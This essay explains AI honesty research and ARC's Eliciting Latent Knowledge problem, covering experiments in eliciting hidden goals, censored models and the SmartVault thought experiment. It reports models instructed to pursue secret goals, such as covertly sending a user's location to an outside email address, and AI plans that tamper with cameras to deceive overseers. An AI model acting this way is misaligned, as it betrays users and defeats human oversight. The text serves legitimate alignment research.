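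When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation changed most scores by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. In another test, the methods had to judge whether political statements were factually correct. All but one group of methods followed the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy.

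The character's opinion matters most for Christiano's question, since predicting it is a crude version of predicting what a person believes. The opinion influenced both kinds of method even though it carried no information. Canavan and colleagues also combined label-free training with an easy labelled task, which helped only partly.

The easy task did help in one case. A probe trained on it and applied to the 70-billion-parameter model separated safe computer commands from malicious ones with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with only 0.67 for the eight-billion-parameter model. This fits the hope that larger models generalise better, but it is one comparison on one task.

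### Training a model to admit what it knows

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, changed what a model says instead of reading its internal activity. They wrote 385 school-level questions and trained GPT-4.1 on two short conversations about each, one in which it answers correctly and one in which it answers incorrectly. In both, a user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies truthfully.

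They tested the model on four long tasks in which its instructions included a hidden goal and an order to keep it secret. In one, the model helps plan a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside email address. Before the training, GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden goal. Afterwards, it nearly always admitted one when it had one, and falsely confessed at most 1% of the time. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0 to 0.98. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task, compared with none before the training.

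Honesty therefore carried over from trivia to something very different, after only 770 examples. Another of their experiments bears on Christiano's concern about errors in the training answers. They chose very hard questions on which GPT-4.1 repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, so that what the model believed differed from the truth. Most of the carry-over disappeared when they trained the model to confirm or deny its answers according to the truth, but much of it returned when they trained it according to what it believed. This supports the idea that even a correct label can damage honesty when it contradicts something the model believes.

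The hidden goals were written in the model's instructions, so it could easily state them. The training also made the model less likely to follow the developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them. It did so 61% of the time, down from 72%, which may explain some of the confessions. Li, Phuong and Tan point out that results may differ for goals acquired in training, since a model can pursue such a goal without being able to describe it.

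Censored models provide a test in which researchers don't have to create the dishonesty. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied two Chinese-developed Qwen3 models that often make false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests. The models sometimes answer correctly, so they have at least some of the relevant knowledge. The researchers asked them 90 questions and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts.

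Training these models on honest answers about unrelated subjects was among the most reliable ways to get true statements from them. Giving them examples of truthful answers in the prompt also worked well, as did removing the chat format. The strongest techniques also helped with larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but none removed all the falsehoods. When the researchers asked a censored model to judge its own replies, it spotted the false ones nearly as well as an uncensored model did. The censored models' false answers are closer to the instrumental policy than Bob's errors are, because developers had trained the models to give particular answers regardless of what they knew.

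### Knowledge that no person has

A test of honesty has to establish what the model believes as well as what is true. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving found that models trained to lie for these tests often can't be shown to believe the opposite of what they say. If a model has come to believe the false answer, a lie detector that finds no lie may be working correctly. They built 13 test models and confirmed the models' hidden beliefs from their written reasoning, but that is possible only when a model writes down what it believes.

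The experiments so far show that ordinary models often hold knowledge they don't report, and that training on easy cases can bring some of it out. But these experiments don't distinguish the intended policy from a sufficiently good version of the instrumental one. Someone has to know the right answers to grade the test, so a model could do well by predicting what a well-informed person would say. Christiano had noticed this about his French experiment. The text that language models learn from contains many honest explanations of French sentences and few convincing false ones, which may push a model towards honesty for reasons that won't apply to knowledge no human has.

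He suggested using a model that had learned to play the computer game StarCraft without reading anything about it. Its explanations of a game couldn't simply repeat what people had written, but experts could still grade them if they understood the game well enough to recognise a false explanation. Where no expert could do that, the intended and instrumental policies would give different answers and nobody could tell which was right.

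## December 2021: eliciting latent knowledge and the search for better training data

By mid-2021 Christiano had described two policies that give the same answers wherever people can check, and he had no reliable way to make training produce the honest one. In December he presented the same problem through a single example, with Mark Xu, his colleague at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In the first half of the report, they look for training data that would teach an AI the right mapping.

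### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It is full of sensors and moving parts, and an AI operates it because no human can work out how to use the parts together to stop a skilled robber. The owner watches the room through a camera.

The AI's central part is a predictor, a model trained to forecast what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions. People say which forecasts look good, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. A search program then runs many sequences of actions through the predictor, and the vault carries out the one whose forecast the second model rates highest.

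People can follow a plan as simple as closing a door, but they have to judge one that moves thousands of parts in a particular order by its predicted footage. Footage of a safe diamond may mean that the diamond is safe, that a fake has replaced it, or that something is covering the camera. The search treats all three alike because it chooses plans only by people's verdicts on the footage. The network's defender of 2019 could go wrong in the same way, but here the search picks the plan and the predictor only forecasts its results. Since the predictor isn't rewarded for fooling the owner, it is a natural place to look for the truth about the diamond.

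The owner could install more cameras and point them at each other. Christiano and colleagues thought this sensible but didn't want to rely on it, because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat every camera, and the owner would have to keep improving the cameras to stay ahead of the AI. Sending a guard to look has the same problem, because in the worst case the AI disables the guard and writes the guard's report itself. The owner could also refuse every plan they can't understand, but then a rival who accepts such plans may do better.

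The predictor seems to have the missing information already. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after a robber has hung a picture in front of the lens, it must have taken the picture into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, an extra part of the network that takes the predictor's internal computation and a question as input, and answers in English. If the owner asks whether the diamond will still be on its pedestal and the reporter answers "no", the owner can reject the plan without knowing how the robbery works.

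### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train the reporter is the naive training strategy of mid-2021. People train it while a weak AI operates the vault, so any tampering is easy to see and they can label the answers reliably. They hope the reporter will still answer correctly when a stronger AI takes over and they can no longer tell what is happening.

To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the predictor uses a Bayes net, a diagram of variables joined by arrows. The probability of each variable's values depends on the variables whose arrows point to it. One variable might be whether the diamond is in the room, and another the voltage on a wire. Let b be the footage so far, a the proposed actions and v the footage that follows. The predictor fixes b and a, computes a joint probability distribution z for all the other variables, and uses z to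 forecast v. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people also think with a Bayes net, but one with different variables. Someone labelling a training example sees b, a and v, and infers the other variables in their own net.

Two reporters could then answer a question q:

- **The direct translator** gives Answer(q, T(z)), where T converts the predictor's variables into the human's.
- **The human simulator** gives Answer(q, Infer(b, a, v)), where Infer works out what a human would believe after seeing the footage and the actions.

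For example, a human might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might have a separate variable for what is at each point in space. The direct translator checks the points until it finds the diamond, then picks the matching value. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions, and ignores everything else the predictor has worked out.

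| What the predictor expects | What the camera will show | Direct translator: is the diamond in the vault? | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trap stops the robber | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The robber walks out with it | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| The robber clumsily tapes a photo over the lens and takes it | The taping, then a photo of the diamond | No | No |
| The robber swaps it for a fake in a way no viewer could detect | What looks like the diamond | No | Yes |

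The first three cases can occur in training, where both reporters match every label and so have the same loss. The data therefore don't determine which one gradient descent will find. The reporters differ only in the last case, where people would give the wrong label. If training finds the human simulator, the search will again favour plans that fool the owner.

This assumes that the labels contain no mistakes for the human simulator to copy. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI had expected such copying to be a problem for powerful AI, because the best predictor of the labels always models the person who gave them. Christiano and colleagues thought people could keep mistakes rare enough to avoid this problem. An AI critic could point out how a label might be wrong, and people could leave out any case that seemed doubtful after the critique. They could also recheck the few examples that most affect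 what the reporter learns. If the reporter needs only 10,000 examples, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is low enough. But in the hardest cases, the honest reporter is complicated and may need far more examples. With a billion examples, the error rate has to be about one in a billion.

The human simulator resembles BAD, the instrumental policy of 2020, but it may contain its own model of a person instead of reusing the predictor's. This makes it harder to rule out, because a method that stops a reporter from using the predictor's knowledge of people doesn't affect a reporter with its own model.

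They also wrote both reporters as short programs for a world that runs on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor knows the rules and tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and they explain the changing counts with objects. One of these objects, called D, is a particular pattern of cells, but people know it only as something that has a size of five and moves diagonally. When asked whether there is a D at a certain place and time, the direct translator adds up the probabilities of all the cell histories that have the pattern there. The human simulator extracts the counts and gives the probability that a human would infer from them, so it would still report a D if some other pattern produced the same counts.

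### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues describe their research as a game between a builder, who proposes methods for training the reporter, and a breaker, who looks for ways those methods could fail.

1. The builder proposes a training strategy, such as using only easy questions.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, such as a predictor and a human with different Bayes nets.
3. The builder says which reporter the strategy should produce in that case. Here it is the direct translator.
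4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy could produce instead. Here it is the human simulator.
5. The builder can ask for more detail, and argue that the breaker's story is inconsistent or that the strategy would find the good reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker has to find another test case. Otherwise the builder needs a new strategy.

The breaker doesn't have to show that the failure is likely. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that no real network will do all its thinking with one large Bayes net. But developers don't choose how gradient descent arranges a predictor, so a strategy that fails whenever the predictor uses a Bayes net depends on luck. Christiano and colleagues feared that a strategy that works for AI of human ability could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. Simple test cases also save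 time, because researchers can examine many strategies on paper in the time it takes to set up one experiment.

The breaker's scenario must be possible, and it must still seem possible when the breaker is asked for details. The game also excludes freak failures, such as a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", because realistic training methods would probably prevent them. Deciding which scenarios are plausible therefore takes some judgment.

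Some readers thought the standard was too strict. A strategy that works for nine out of ten possible predictors loses the game, as does one that works for one in ten, although the first would reduce the danger much more. Christiano himself thought there was only about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution was possible. A counterexample also gives little indication of when a strategy will fail. Christiano and colleagues give the rough example of a method that fails for a tidy Bayes net with a billion parameters but might keep working for a messy real AI until it had a trillion. They still saw value in the losing strategies, and said they would use many of them together if someone gave them a powerful AI with little time to prepare.

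Outsiders could join the game in early 2022. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* required every new proposal to address the counterexamples the center had already posted. The center received 197 proposals and gave prizes to 32.

### Labels from a human operator

The easy questions don't separate the two reporters because a viewer could work out all of the labels. The builder next proposes getting labels from someone who knows more. A trusted human operates the vault by hand, tries to fool the people watching, and then says what really happened.

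Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a human could think of. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42, and plans to use number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that any of them was used, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. If observers check three weaknesses at random, they will miss the one the operator used 97% of the time. A reporter that simulates an observer will get many labels wrong, while the direct translator will be right whenever the predictor has modeled the trick.

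This strategy gives the trainers the advantage the agent had in the 2016 oracle game, because someone on their side now knows the secret and can reveal it.

The breaker answers with a more thorough human simulator, which works out what a human would conclude after checking all 100 weaknesses. Christiano and colleagues argue that this reporter will match the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does, so no training example will favour the direct translator. If the predictor correctly forecast that the footage would look normal, it must have identified the weakness the operator used, so the human simulator can identify it too. If the predictor missed the weakness, the direct translator also gives the wrong answer.

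The argument is less secure for tricks that are easy to set up but very hard to detect. An operator can encrypt a message in a moment, for example, but an observer might need astronomically long to read it. Christiano and colleagues replied that such a case could defeat both reporters. They left open whether cleverly chosen hard cases could give the direct translator an advantage.

The thorough simulator still uses only human concepts, so it fails once the vault's AI uses knowledge that no human has. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that corrupts the computer's memory through a property of transistors that people don't understand. A human operator who carried out this attack would probably have found it by accident and would be as surprised as the observers, so a reporter that predicts what the operator would say will miss the tampering.

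Readers suggested other sources of better labels, including a ladder of evaluators that ran from someone very easy to fool up to a person of normal ability at step 100. The reporter would be penalized heavily whenever a stronger evaluator caught a false answer that had fooled a weaker one, and might learn never to deceive anyone. The objection was that after a few steps it might instead learn to answer as evaluator 100 would, since no label comes from anyone better.

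Another suggestion was to train the AI in a simulated vault, where the trainers can look up the diamond's true position. Someone who had worked on moving robots from simulation to reality replied that the move is already extremely difficult for simple robots. It gets harder as the AI gets smarter, because a smarter AI can notice more differences between the simulation and the real world.

### Using AI to widen human understanding

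If humans lack the necessary knowledge, the builder can try to provide it. People extend their Bayes nets by reading, arguing and running experiments, which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science". AI assistants could do this much faster. With their help, an operator could devise attacks that no unaided human would think of and label them correctly. A reporter limited to the original human concepts would get those labels wrong.

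The assistants have to be trustworthy, and amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling are meant to make them so. Christiano already knew of serious problems with these methods, including the arguments with hidden flaws that he and Barnes had described a year earlier. He and his colleagues set those problems aside and assumed the methods would produce assistants that do science and describe the results as honestly as their abilities and resources allow. They concluded that the strategy could fail even then, so fixing debate or amplification would not be enough.

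The breaker argues that gradient descent may acquire some knowledge with less effort than science does. Training adjusts the predictor in whatever way improves its forecasts, even if nobody understands the adjustments, whereas science adds only what people can understand. There is no obvious reason why both should need the same effort to acquire the same knowledge.

Suppose training the predictor takes 100 units of computation and a competitive solution can add ten. If teaching people everything the predictor knows would take 1,000 units, the extra ten will teach them only a small part. The bad reporter answers as a human who had learned that part would. Its answers match every label, because the operator and the assistants know no more than that human, but it fails when the vault exploits something outside that part.

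This is the weakest step in the argument, because Christiano and colleagues don't measure the cost of understanding. They compare two imagined systems: a more powerful version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and a model that can break down and explain why a particular protein folds as it does. They find it very plausible that the second would cost significantly more to train. AlphaFold is good evidence that a network can predict well without giving its users an explanation, but it doesn't establish how much an explanation would cost.

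Labeling a plan for the vault may also require less than the illustration suggests. People have to know that the diamond will be gone, which they could know without a full theory of how the robbery works. But they would need some reason to believe it, and an argument they could check step by step might again be very long.

In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues admit that a good argument could overturn the counterexample. A builder might show that groups of humans doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. They don't see how the builder would do this, because the breaker can say "no" each time the builder asks whether people could learn some fact in a certain way. The breaker needs only one kind of dangerous knowledge that takes few resources to train and many to explain, while the builder has to rule out every such kind. The counterexample therefore remains possible, which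 is enough for the breaker to win the game but is weak evidence about how many resources explanations will take in practice.

The disadvantage is also unlikely to be large for all knowledge. If an AI modeled the physical world as vibrating strings, Christiano and colleagues would consider this an unusually good candidate for science beating gradient descent, because scientists can track how the new structures produce the old ones. Their claim is more convincing for the intuition-like knowledge that worried Christiano in 2020, which may be impossible to state briefly. Developers might also need gradient descent only for narrow models, such as one that predicts protein shapes, and could then avoid training a single model with an incomprehensible picture of everything. Christiano and colleagues ignored this hope because they wanted a method that works even if broad, incomprehensible models turn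 out to be the most useful.

One reader asked whether AI help would solve the problem if it could use unlimited resources. The answer was a guess that it wouldn't, at least without a lot more work, although the counterexamples were less obvious and stranger. In reply to a similar question, ARC said it knew of no solution whose only drawback was needing vast resources, and that finding one would be major progress. The argument that AI help would fail even with unlimited resources was therefore less developed than the argument that it would need too many.

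Another proposal was to reward the predictor for using concepts that people can understand, so that there would be less to explain. ARC again objected that this could make the predictor less competitive. If training the reporter costs 10% as much as training the predictor, doubling the reporter's cost raises the total by only about 9%. Restricting the predictor could hurt competitiveness much more, because the concepts it loses may be the ones that make it efficient.

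### When the best model has no diamond in it

If gradient descent finds better models than science does, people could adopt those models as their own. Imitative generalisation aims to make this possible by searching for the change in human beliefs that leads to the best human predictions. In the vault example, a human with AI assistants would adopt the best Bayes net that could be found with roughly the resources needed to train the predictor, then use it to operate the vault and label the results. Christiano and colleagues considered this even more speculative than debate and amplification, but again assumed that the technical difficulties could be overcome. The labels would then draw on more knowledge than science could have provided with the same resources, and would expose a reporter that simulates a less knowledgeable human.

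The builder hopes that the new net will add to what people know and leave the familiar parts unchanged. For example, it might include a better theory of transistors while keeping the variables for diamonds and robbers. But the search selects for good predictions, and the net that predicts best may have no such variables. A person who adopts it could forecast the footage in detail without being able to say whether the diamond is safe, and could label only what the camera shows. A variable called "diamond" that remained but changed its meaning might be even worse, because the person might not notice.

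Imitative generalisation includes a penalty for beliefs that humans find implausible, which should count against a world without diamonds. But, as in Barnes's husky example, the penalty is fixed, while the benefit of better predictions grows with the amount of data.

The mismatch could take several forms. An AI might think in terms of atoms where people think of solid objects. It might also think at a higher level than people do, predicting events from principles about how ideas spread through a society without representing what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues worried most about messy mismatches, where the AI's concepts are neither more detailed nor more general than human ones, and people may not even recognise them as concepts. Large language models already contain some structures that researchers can recognise and many that they can't. This doesn't show that the models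 think in alien ways, and Christiano and colleagues thought the models might mostly use familiar concepts that nobody has found yet.

Even an unfamiliar net could be useful, because understanding a model may be easier than discovering it. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens giving us the program that simulates our universe. Civilisation might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out the program's rules. But people who could watch it run, and see themselves in the video it produces, might match its parts to familiar things in a few years. The right match might be obvious once someone found it.

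Christiano and colleagues weren't satisfied with that hope. They wanted to describe how people would recognise the right match for any net, using a procedure that a large team could carry out given enough time. This problem is ontology identification, the bridging problem of 2019. Without such a procedure, people are in the same position as the vault's owner. They have a model that predicts extremely well and a set of questions they can answer with confidence, but both the direct translator and a human simulator fit those answers.

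Each improvement in the labels had allowed an equal improvement in the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues concluded that better data alone would not be enough, and that training would also have to favour the direct translator based on how it computes its answers.

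## How ELK narrowed the question of what a model knows

Calling the human simulator dishonest implies that the predictor knows the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues had no formal definition of knowledge and didn't expect to have one before they solved the problem, so they restricted ELK to cases where hardly anyone would dispute that the predictor knows the fact in question.

### The problem statement

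The starting point is a model M that developers would train if safety didn't concern them. M could forecast video, predict how people label images, or learn to act through reinforcement. A solution to ELK supplies two things:

- a modified model M⁺, which takes the same inputs as M, produces the same outputs, and can then answer a question Q in natural language;
- a way to train M⁺ that uses about as much computation as training M.

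The trained M⁺ has to meet three conditions:

1. It runs about as fast as M.
2. When nobody asks it a question, its loss is about as low as M's.
3. When somebody asks Q, it doesn't give an answer A that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another answer A′.

The first two conditions make the solution competitive. The third is weaker than a requirement that answers be true. If a robber fools the predictor as well as the owner, M⁺ can answer that the diamond is safe and still meet the condition. But answering "I can't tell" would presumably violate the condition if the model can tell that the diamond isn't safe, because "no" would be a better answer.

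The SmartVault has a separate predictor, but M doesn't need one. Christiano and colleagues note that the statement carries over almost word for word to an agent trained by reinforcement learning, or to any other system that has gained useful knowledge through gradient descent.

### Seven tests for knowledge

Christiano and colleagues list seven features that together are strong evidence that a model knew a better answer than the one it gave. For example, in one SmartVault case, a robber swaps the diamond for a convincing fake. The predictor correctly forecasts footage of a diamond, but when the owner asks whether the diamond is still in the room, the reporter answers "yes" (A) instead of "no" (A′).

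| Test | The swapped diamond |
|---|---|
| Q is plainly about something in the world, Z, both here and in the training examples | Z is whether the diamond is in the room |
| A and A′ are very different | "Yes" and "no" |
| Z has observable effects that people roughly understand | A diamond in the room normally shows up on camera |
| The model understands how people use the relevant words, and answers correctly when people can work out Z | It can predict what people say about diamonds, and it reports clumsy thefts |
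| Z matters to the loss, so the best output depends on it | A predictor that lost track of the diamond would get a lot of footage wrong |
| A feature of the model's computation reliably tracks Z, and this lowers the loss | Part of the computation follows the diamond into the robber's pack |
| On this input, because of that feature, the output has a much lower loss than it would if A were the better answer | The forecast fits a world where the robber has taken the diamond |

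The last test is the hardest to apply because the result depends on which counterfactual people choose. Christiano and colleagues ask for "some kind of counterfactual" in which A is the better answer. If the robber had put down the fake and left the diamond, the camera would show two stones and a forecast of one would be badly wrong, so the model passes. If no robber had come, the diamond would also still be there, but the same forecast would be right, so the model fails. The first counterfactual seems fairer because it changes less about the situation, but the test doesn't require it.

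A model could also know something without passing every test, since Christiano and colleagues don't offer the tests as necessary conditions. Even if the breaker describes a case that passes all seven, the builder can argue that the model didn't really know, and people have to judge who is right.

The human simulator gives the wrong answer however simple the question is and however well the predictor understands the theft. While failures are this blatant, the lack of a definition of what a model knows is tolerable. It would matter more for better proposals, which would fail in subtler ways. Christiano and colleagues thought that reaching a point where people could reasonably argue about what the AI knew would itself be significant progress.

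In 2019, an overseer had to match any beliefs that a reasonable method could read into a computation. ELK's tests cover only the beliefs that are hardest to deny. For example, if someone replaces the diamond's atoms one by one with new carbon atoms over many years, it isn't clear whether the diamond is gone, so the breaker can't win with that case.

### Narrow elicitation

Christiano and colleagues call this restricted aim narrow elicitation. It covers only questions that already mean something to the person asking and whose answers would be clear to anyone who understood what was happening. The AI doesn't have to settle borderline cases or teach people new concepts. Narrow elicitation also allows for important events that people have no way to ask about. ARC kept the restriction when it offered prizes for proposals, asking for honest answers to "straightforward" questions.

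The most important questions are about why things look normal. If a forecast shows people living normal lives, the ordinary explanation is that the AI kept them safe and the cameras worked. But someone might have pointed the cameras at a moving picture, replaced the people with machines, or trained actors to look happy. Each of these would look normal only because someone worked to make it look that way. The AI has to distinguish the ordinary explanation from the others, but it doesn't have to describe what happened instead. It can even attribute the footage to chance.

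"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses a chair as one of its clear cases. The AI represents the world as constantly changing physical fields, while people think of solid objects that persist. If someone asks whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago, the AI should normally say yes, because the chair looks the same at 7:06 as at 7:05 due to its being the same chair. If somebody has secretly replaced it with an identical one, it is plainly wrong to say that the chair has just been standing there. This is still wrong if they replaced it one tiny piece at a time, even though people might then disagree about whether it is the "same" chair.

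A borderline case involves tiny machines in Bob's brain. Alice asks him for a random number from 1 to 10, and the machines influence a neuron so that he says 7. Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the explanation, because people don't know the detailed chemistry that normally produces such a choice and so have no beliefs about it that the machines would make false. But if Alice asks for the capital of France and a machine makes Bob say "Paris", the AI can't claim that he answered from what he learned at school, because people normally explain such an answer that way and here the explanation is false.

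What counts as a failure therefore depends partly on who is asking. A neuroscientist who understood how people pick random numbers could reasonably expect a fuller answer than "randomness".

### Why narrow answers might be enough

Christiano and colleagues saw a good chance that narrow answers would be enough to use powerful AI safely, even though they wouldn't settle which distant future would be best. If AI can keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions to their future selves. Safety also shouldn't require many borderline judgments, because by the time it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

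To turn this into a goal for an AI, they sketched a chain of delegation:

1. The AI considers many possible futures. A person asks narrow questions about the versions of herself that might exist in 24 hours. One has eaten and another has missed a meal. She chooses the version she would most trust to decide what happens next.
2. The AI predicts which later version that one would choose, then which version the next would choose, and so on. Any of them can choose somebody else who seems wiser.
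3. After many steps, the AI takes the action that the final delegate would like best.

Each delegate judges only the next short step, but later ones have had much longer to learn and think. The sketch leaves out some complications. For instance, the world isn't predictable enough to pick a single future person, so people would have to choose between probability distributions over delegates.

The argument needs four assumptions:

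- It is fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while the AI carries out complex plans to gain influence and keep options open.
- People accept a future in which AI looks after their basic needs and otherwise mostly waits for them to decide what is good. Doing so doesn't stop the AI from acquiring resources.
- The AI can reason at a basic level about what people want and what their future selves would say.
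- The people involved are basically reasonable and can follow this sort of reasoning themselves.

One objection is that small errors add up. Suppose each daily choice has a one in 10,000 chance of sending the chain permanently off course. Over ten years, or about 3,650 choices, the chance of this is about 31%. Christiano and colleagues reply that people run the same risk without AI, because their choices today affect who they become tomorrow. The comparison holds for people's own mistakes, but here the AI also has to predict the choices, and its mistakes add to the risk.

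An AI also can't predict in detail what people will want in the distant future. The reply is that it mostly doesn't need to. It has to keep people safe, gain influence they can use in many ways, and recognise that they would object to losing control. A competing unaligned AI must make similar plans for later copies of itself, so the aligned AI's main extra task is to understand what people want in the near term.

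Manipulation is a harder problem. In one example, a brilliant marketer chooses a ten-second advert for a woman to watch, and five years later she decides to devote herself to making paperclips. A narrow reporter can treat the advert's effect on her as chance, so none of her questions will reveal the manipulation. Christiano and colleagues propose comparing her with the people she might have become. In their proposal, she could have seen any of 1,000 adverts and had no preference among them. If 999 of the resulting people think the paperclips are a bad idea, the AI should discount the one who disagrees.

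This requires the AI to work out what would have happened if the marketer had acted differently, which could remain an open problem even if someone solves narrow ELK. Averaging can also give the wrong result. For example, if people reasoned well in their usual atmosphere but slowly went mad in most others, the average version of a person would be mad. Christiano and colleagues would therefore let the AI override the average and favour conditions similar to the ones people are adapted to. The AI would then have to judge which unfamiliar conditions are similar enough, which no narrow question can settle.

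The AI might also find it easier to make people satisfied with a bad outcome than to produce a good one. The proposed remedy is to have people outside a possible future evaluate it, so that the AI gains nothing by manipulating the people inside it.

*Implications of automated ontology identification* raises the puzzle of where information about human values would come from if a method learned only from answers to objective questions, yet its results required an understanding of those values. One commenter's first reaction was that it came from assuming a true boundary between right and wrong answers. In the delegation scheme, much of the information comes from the people who choose the delegates. The reporter can tell someone that she will miss a meal without knowing how much she minds. The puzzle is more serious for words such as "safe" and "healthy", which partly express value judgments,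 and the scheme depends on their ordinary uses being clear enough.

### Ontology identification before ELK

Christiano and colleagues gave much of the credit for the problem to earlier researchers at MIRI, who had asked what happens to an AI's goal when its picture of the world changes. The first write-up they knew of was *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), from the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. It considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its own model of the world. If the agent replaces that model, the goal may no longer be well defined, and the agent can't plan until it works out what the goal now means.

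De Blanc suggested a solution that uses bisimulation, which roughly means matching up states of two systems that behave alike. Christiano and colleagues thought it would make the same mistake as the human simulator. If someone has tampered with the sensors in state X so that people think they are in state Y, translating X as Y reproduces the behaviour people expect, so the method favours that translation.

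In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asked how to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. He chose diamond because it seems easy to define. *Ontology identification*, an article on the same problem, defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. But this definition only helps if the AI's model contains carbon atoms. If its programmers treat carbon atoms as basic and the AI then discovers nuclear physics, its new model will contain protons, neutrons and electrons, and something will have to identify which of these make up carbon atoms.

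The AI researcher John Wentworth posed a similar question, which he called the pointers problem. An agent's model contains variables that the agent never observes directly. Wentworth asked which functions of which variables in the world, or in somebody else's model, correspond to them. Christiano and colleagues considered this problem essentially equivalent to ontology identification, and Wentworth thought it made up most of outer alignment.

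ELK requires less than these earlier problems did. A diamond maximiser needs a definition of diamond that holds up in strange situations, because it will fill the universe with whatever fits that definition. The SmartVault's owner only wants to know whether an ordinary diamond is still there. Christiano and colleagues make the same point with an AI that builds a strawberry from scratch. The reporter doesn't have to determine whether the result is really a strawberry, but it must not report that the strawberry grew on a plant.

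ELK also specifies that the model comes from gradient descent, and it assumes less about whether the model's internals will resemble a picture of the world. Christiano and colleagues considered calling their text "narrow ontology identification". After talking to other researchers, including some at MIRI, they chose a new name that would mean more to people who work on machine learning.

### Where informed oversight fits

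In 2016, MIRI's agenda by Taylor and colleagues listed informed oversight separately from the problem of defining goals by the state of the world instead of by observations. Five years later, Christiano and colleagues included the second problem in their list of similar problem statements but mentioned informed oversight only in a footnote, as one of nine examples of writing on possible obstacles to debate and amplification. The Alignment Research Center's announcement of ELK likewise mentions ontology identification but not informed oversight.

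The two problems still overlap. If M is the plagiarising agent of 2016 and Q asks whether it copied a book, ELK forbids it to deny what it knows. The case of the agent that hides an encrypted message in a picture of a cat is less clear. The message looks like random bits to the overseer, so it may fail the third test, which requires observable effects that people understand.

Christiano drew some of the connections between 2016 and 2021 himself. He returned to informed oversight by name in 2019. He linked *Inaccessible Information* (2020) to the hard cases for universality and described it as part of a long process of pinning down an obstacle to amplification. In the ELK text, he and his colleagues say that he reached ontology identification through imitative generalisation, and they credit his 2021 work on honest answers for the structure of one of their algorithms. But their account of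 related work doesn't present ELK as a new version of informed oversight. Readers drew some of the other connections, and one later commented that *Inaccessible Information* looked like a stepping stone towards ELK.

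## Penalties meant to favour honest answers, and ARC's later work

Since better training data could not separate the direct translator from the human simulator, Christiano and colleagues turned to how each reporter computes its answers. They added a penalty, known as a regulariser, to the training objective:

total loss = loss on the answers + λ · penalty

λ sets the weight of the penalty. With error-free labels, the two reporters score equally on the first term, so training picks the one with the lower penalty. ARC tried five penalties, hoping to find one that would always be lower for the direct translator.

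### Short reporters and fast reporters

A penalty on complexity seems to favour the direct translator, which only needs to define each human concept in the predictor's terms, while the human simulator has to contain a full description of how people understand the world.

But the simulator's length depends only on the people it simulates, while the translator's grows with the size of the predictor. Suppose the simulator takes 1,000,000 units to describe, and the translator takes one unit for every 100 nodes (variables) in the predictor's Bayes net. With ten million nodes, the translator takes 100,000 units, so a penalty on length strongly favours it. The two are equally long at 100 million nodes. At a billion nodes, the translator takes ten million units, and the penalty favours the simulator.

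Training a separate reporter for a single question would help, because the translator would need only a few concepts while the simulator would still need the whole human model. If this made the translator a thousand times shorter, the tie would move to predictors with 100 billion nodes, but the simulator would still be shorter for larger ones. In Christiano and colleagues' example of counting the people in a room, the translation gets longer as the predictor's physics moves from solid objects to molecules, atoms and fields. They admitted that this can't go on forever, because the physical world is only finitely complex, but expected other mismatches to have the same effect.

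A penalty on computation time looks more promising. The simulator has to infer a person's whole picture of the situation to answer even one question, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. A very large predictor is again a problem, since consulting a large share of ten trillion nodes is slow. But inference can be extremely hard, and the translator can reuse the inference the predictor has already done, so its advantage might grow as the predictor gets larger.

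This fails if the training questions need only easy inference. The simulator then takes a fixed amount of time, and the translator is slower than the simulator if the predictor is large enough. Harder questions might help, but both reporters might be unable to answer some, such as those about the operator's encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues would have accepted a reporter that used direct translation as one of several tricks, because people might then be able to extract that part.

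### What the reporter reads

The predictor computes its forecast of the footage last, so a reporter that depends on that forecast is suspicious. The third penalty increases with all the computation needed to produce the parts of the predictor that a reporter reads, plus the reporter's own computation. Suppose that in a ten-minute forecast, a robber takes the diamond at minute three and leaves a fake screen that rips at minute nine. The direct translator can answer once the predictor has computed the first three minutes, but the human simulator needs the computation through minute nine to determine whether a viewer will notice.

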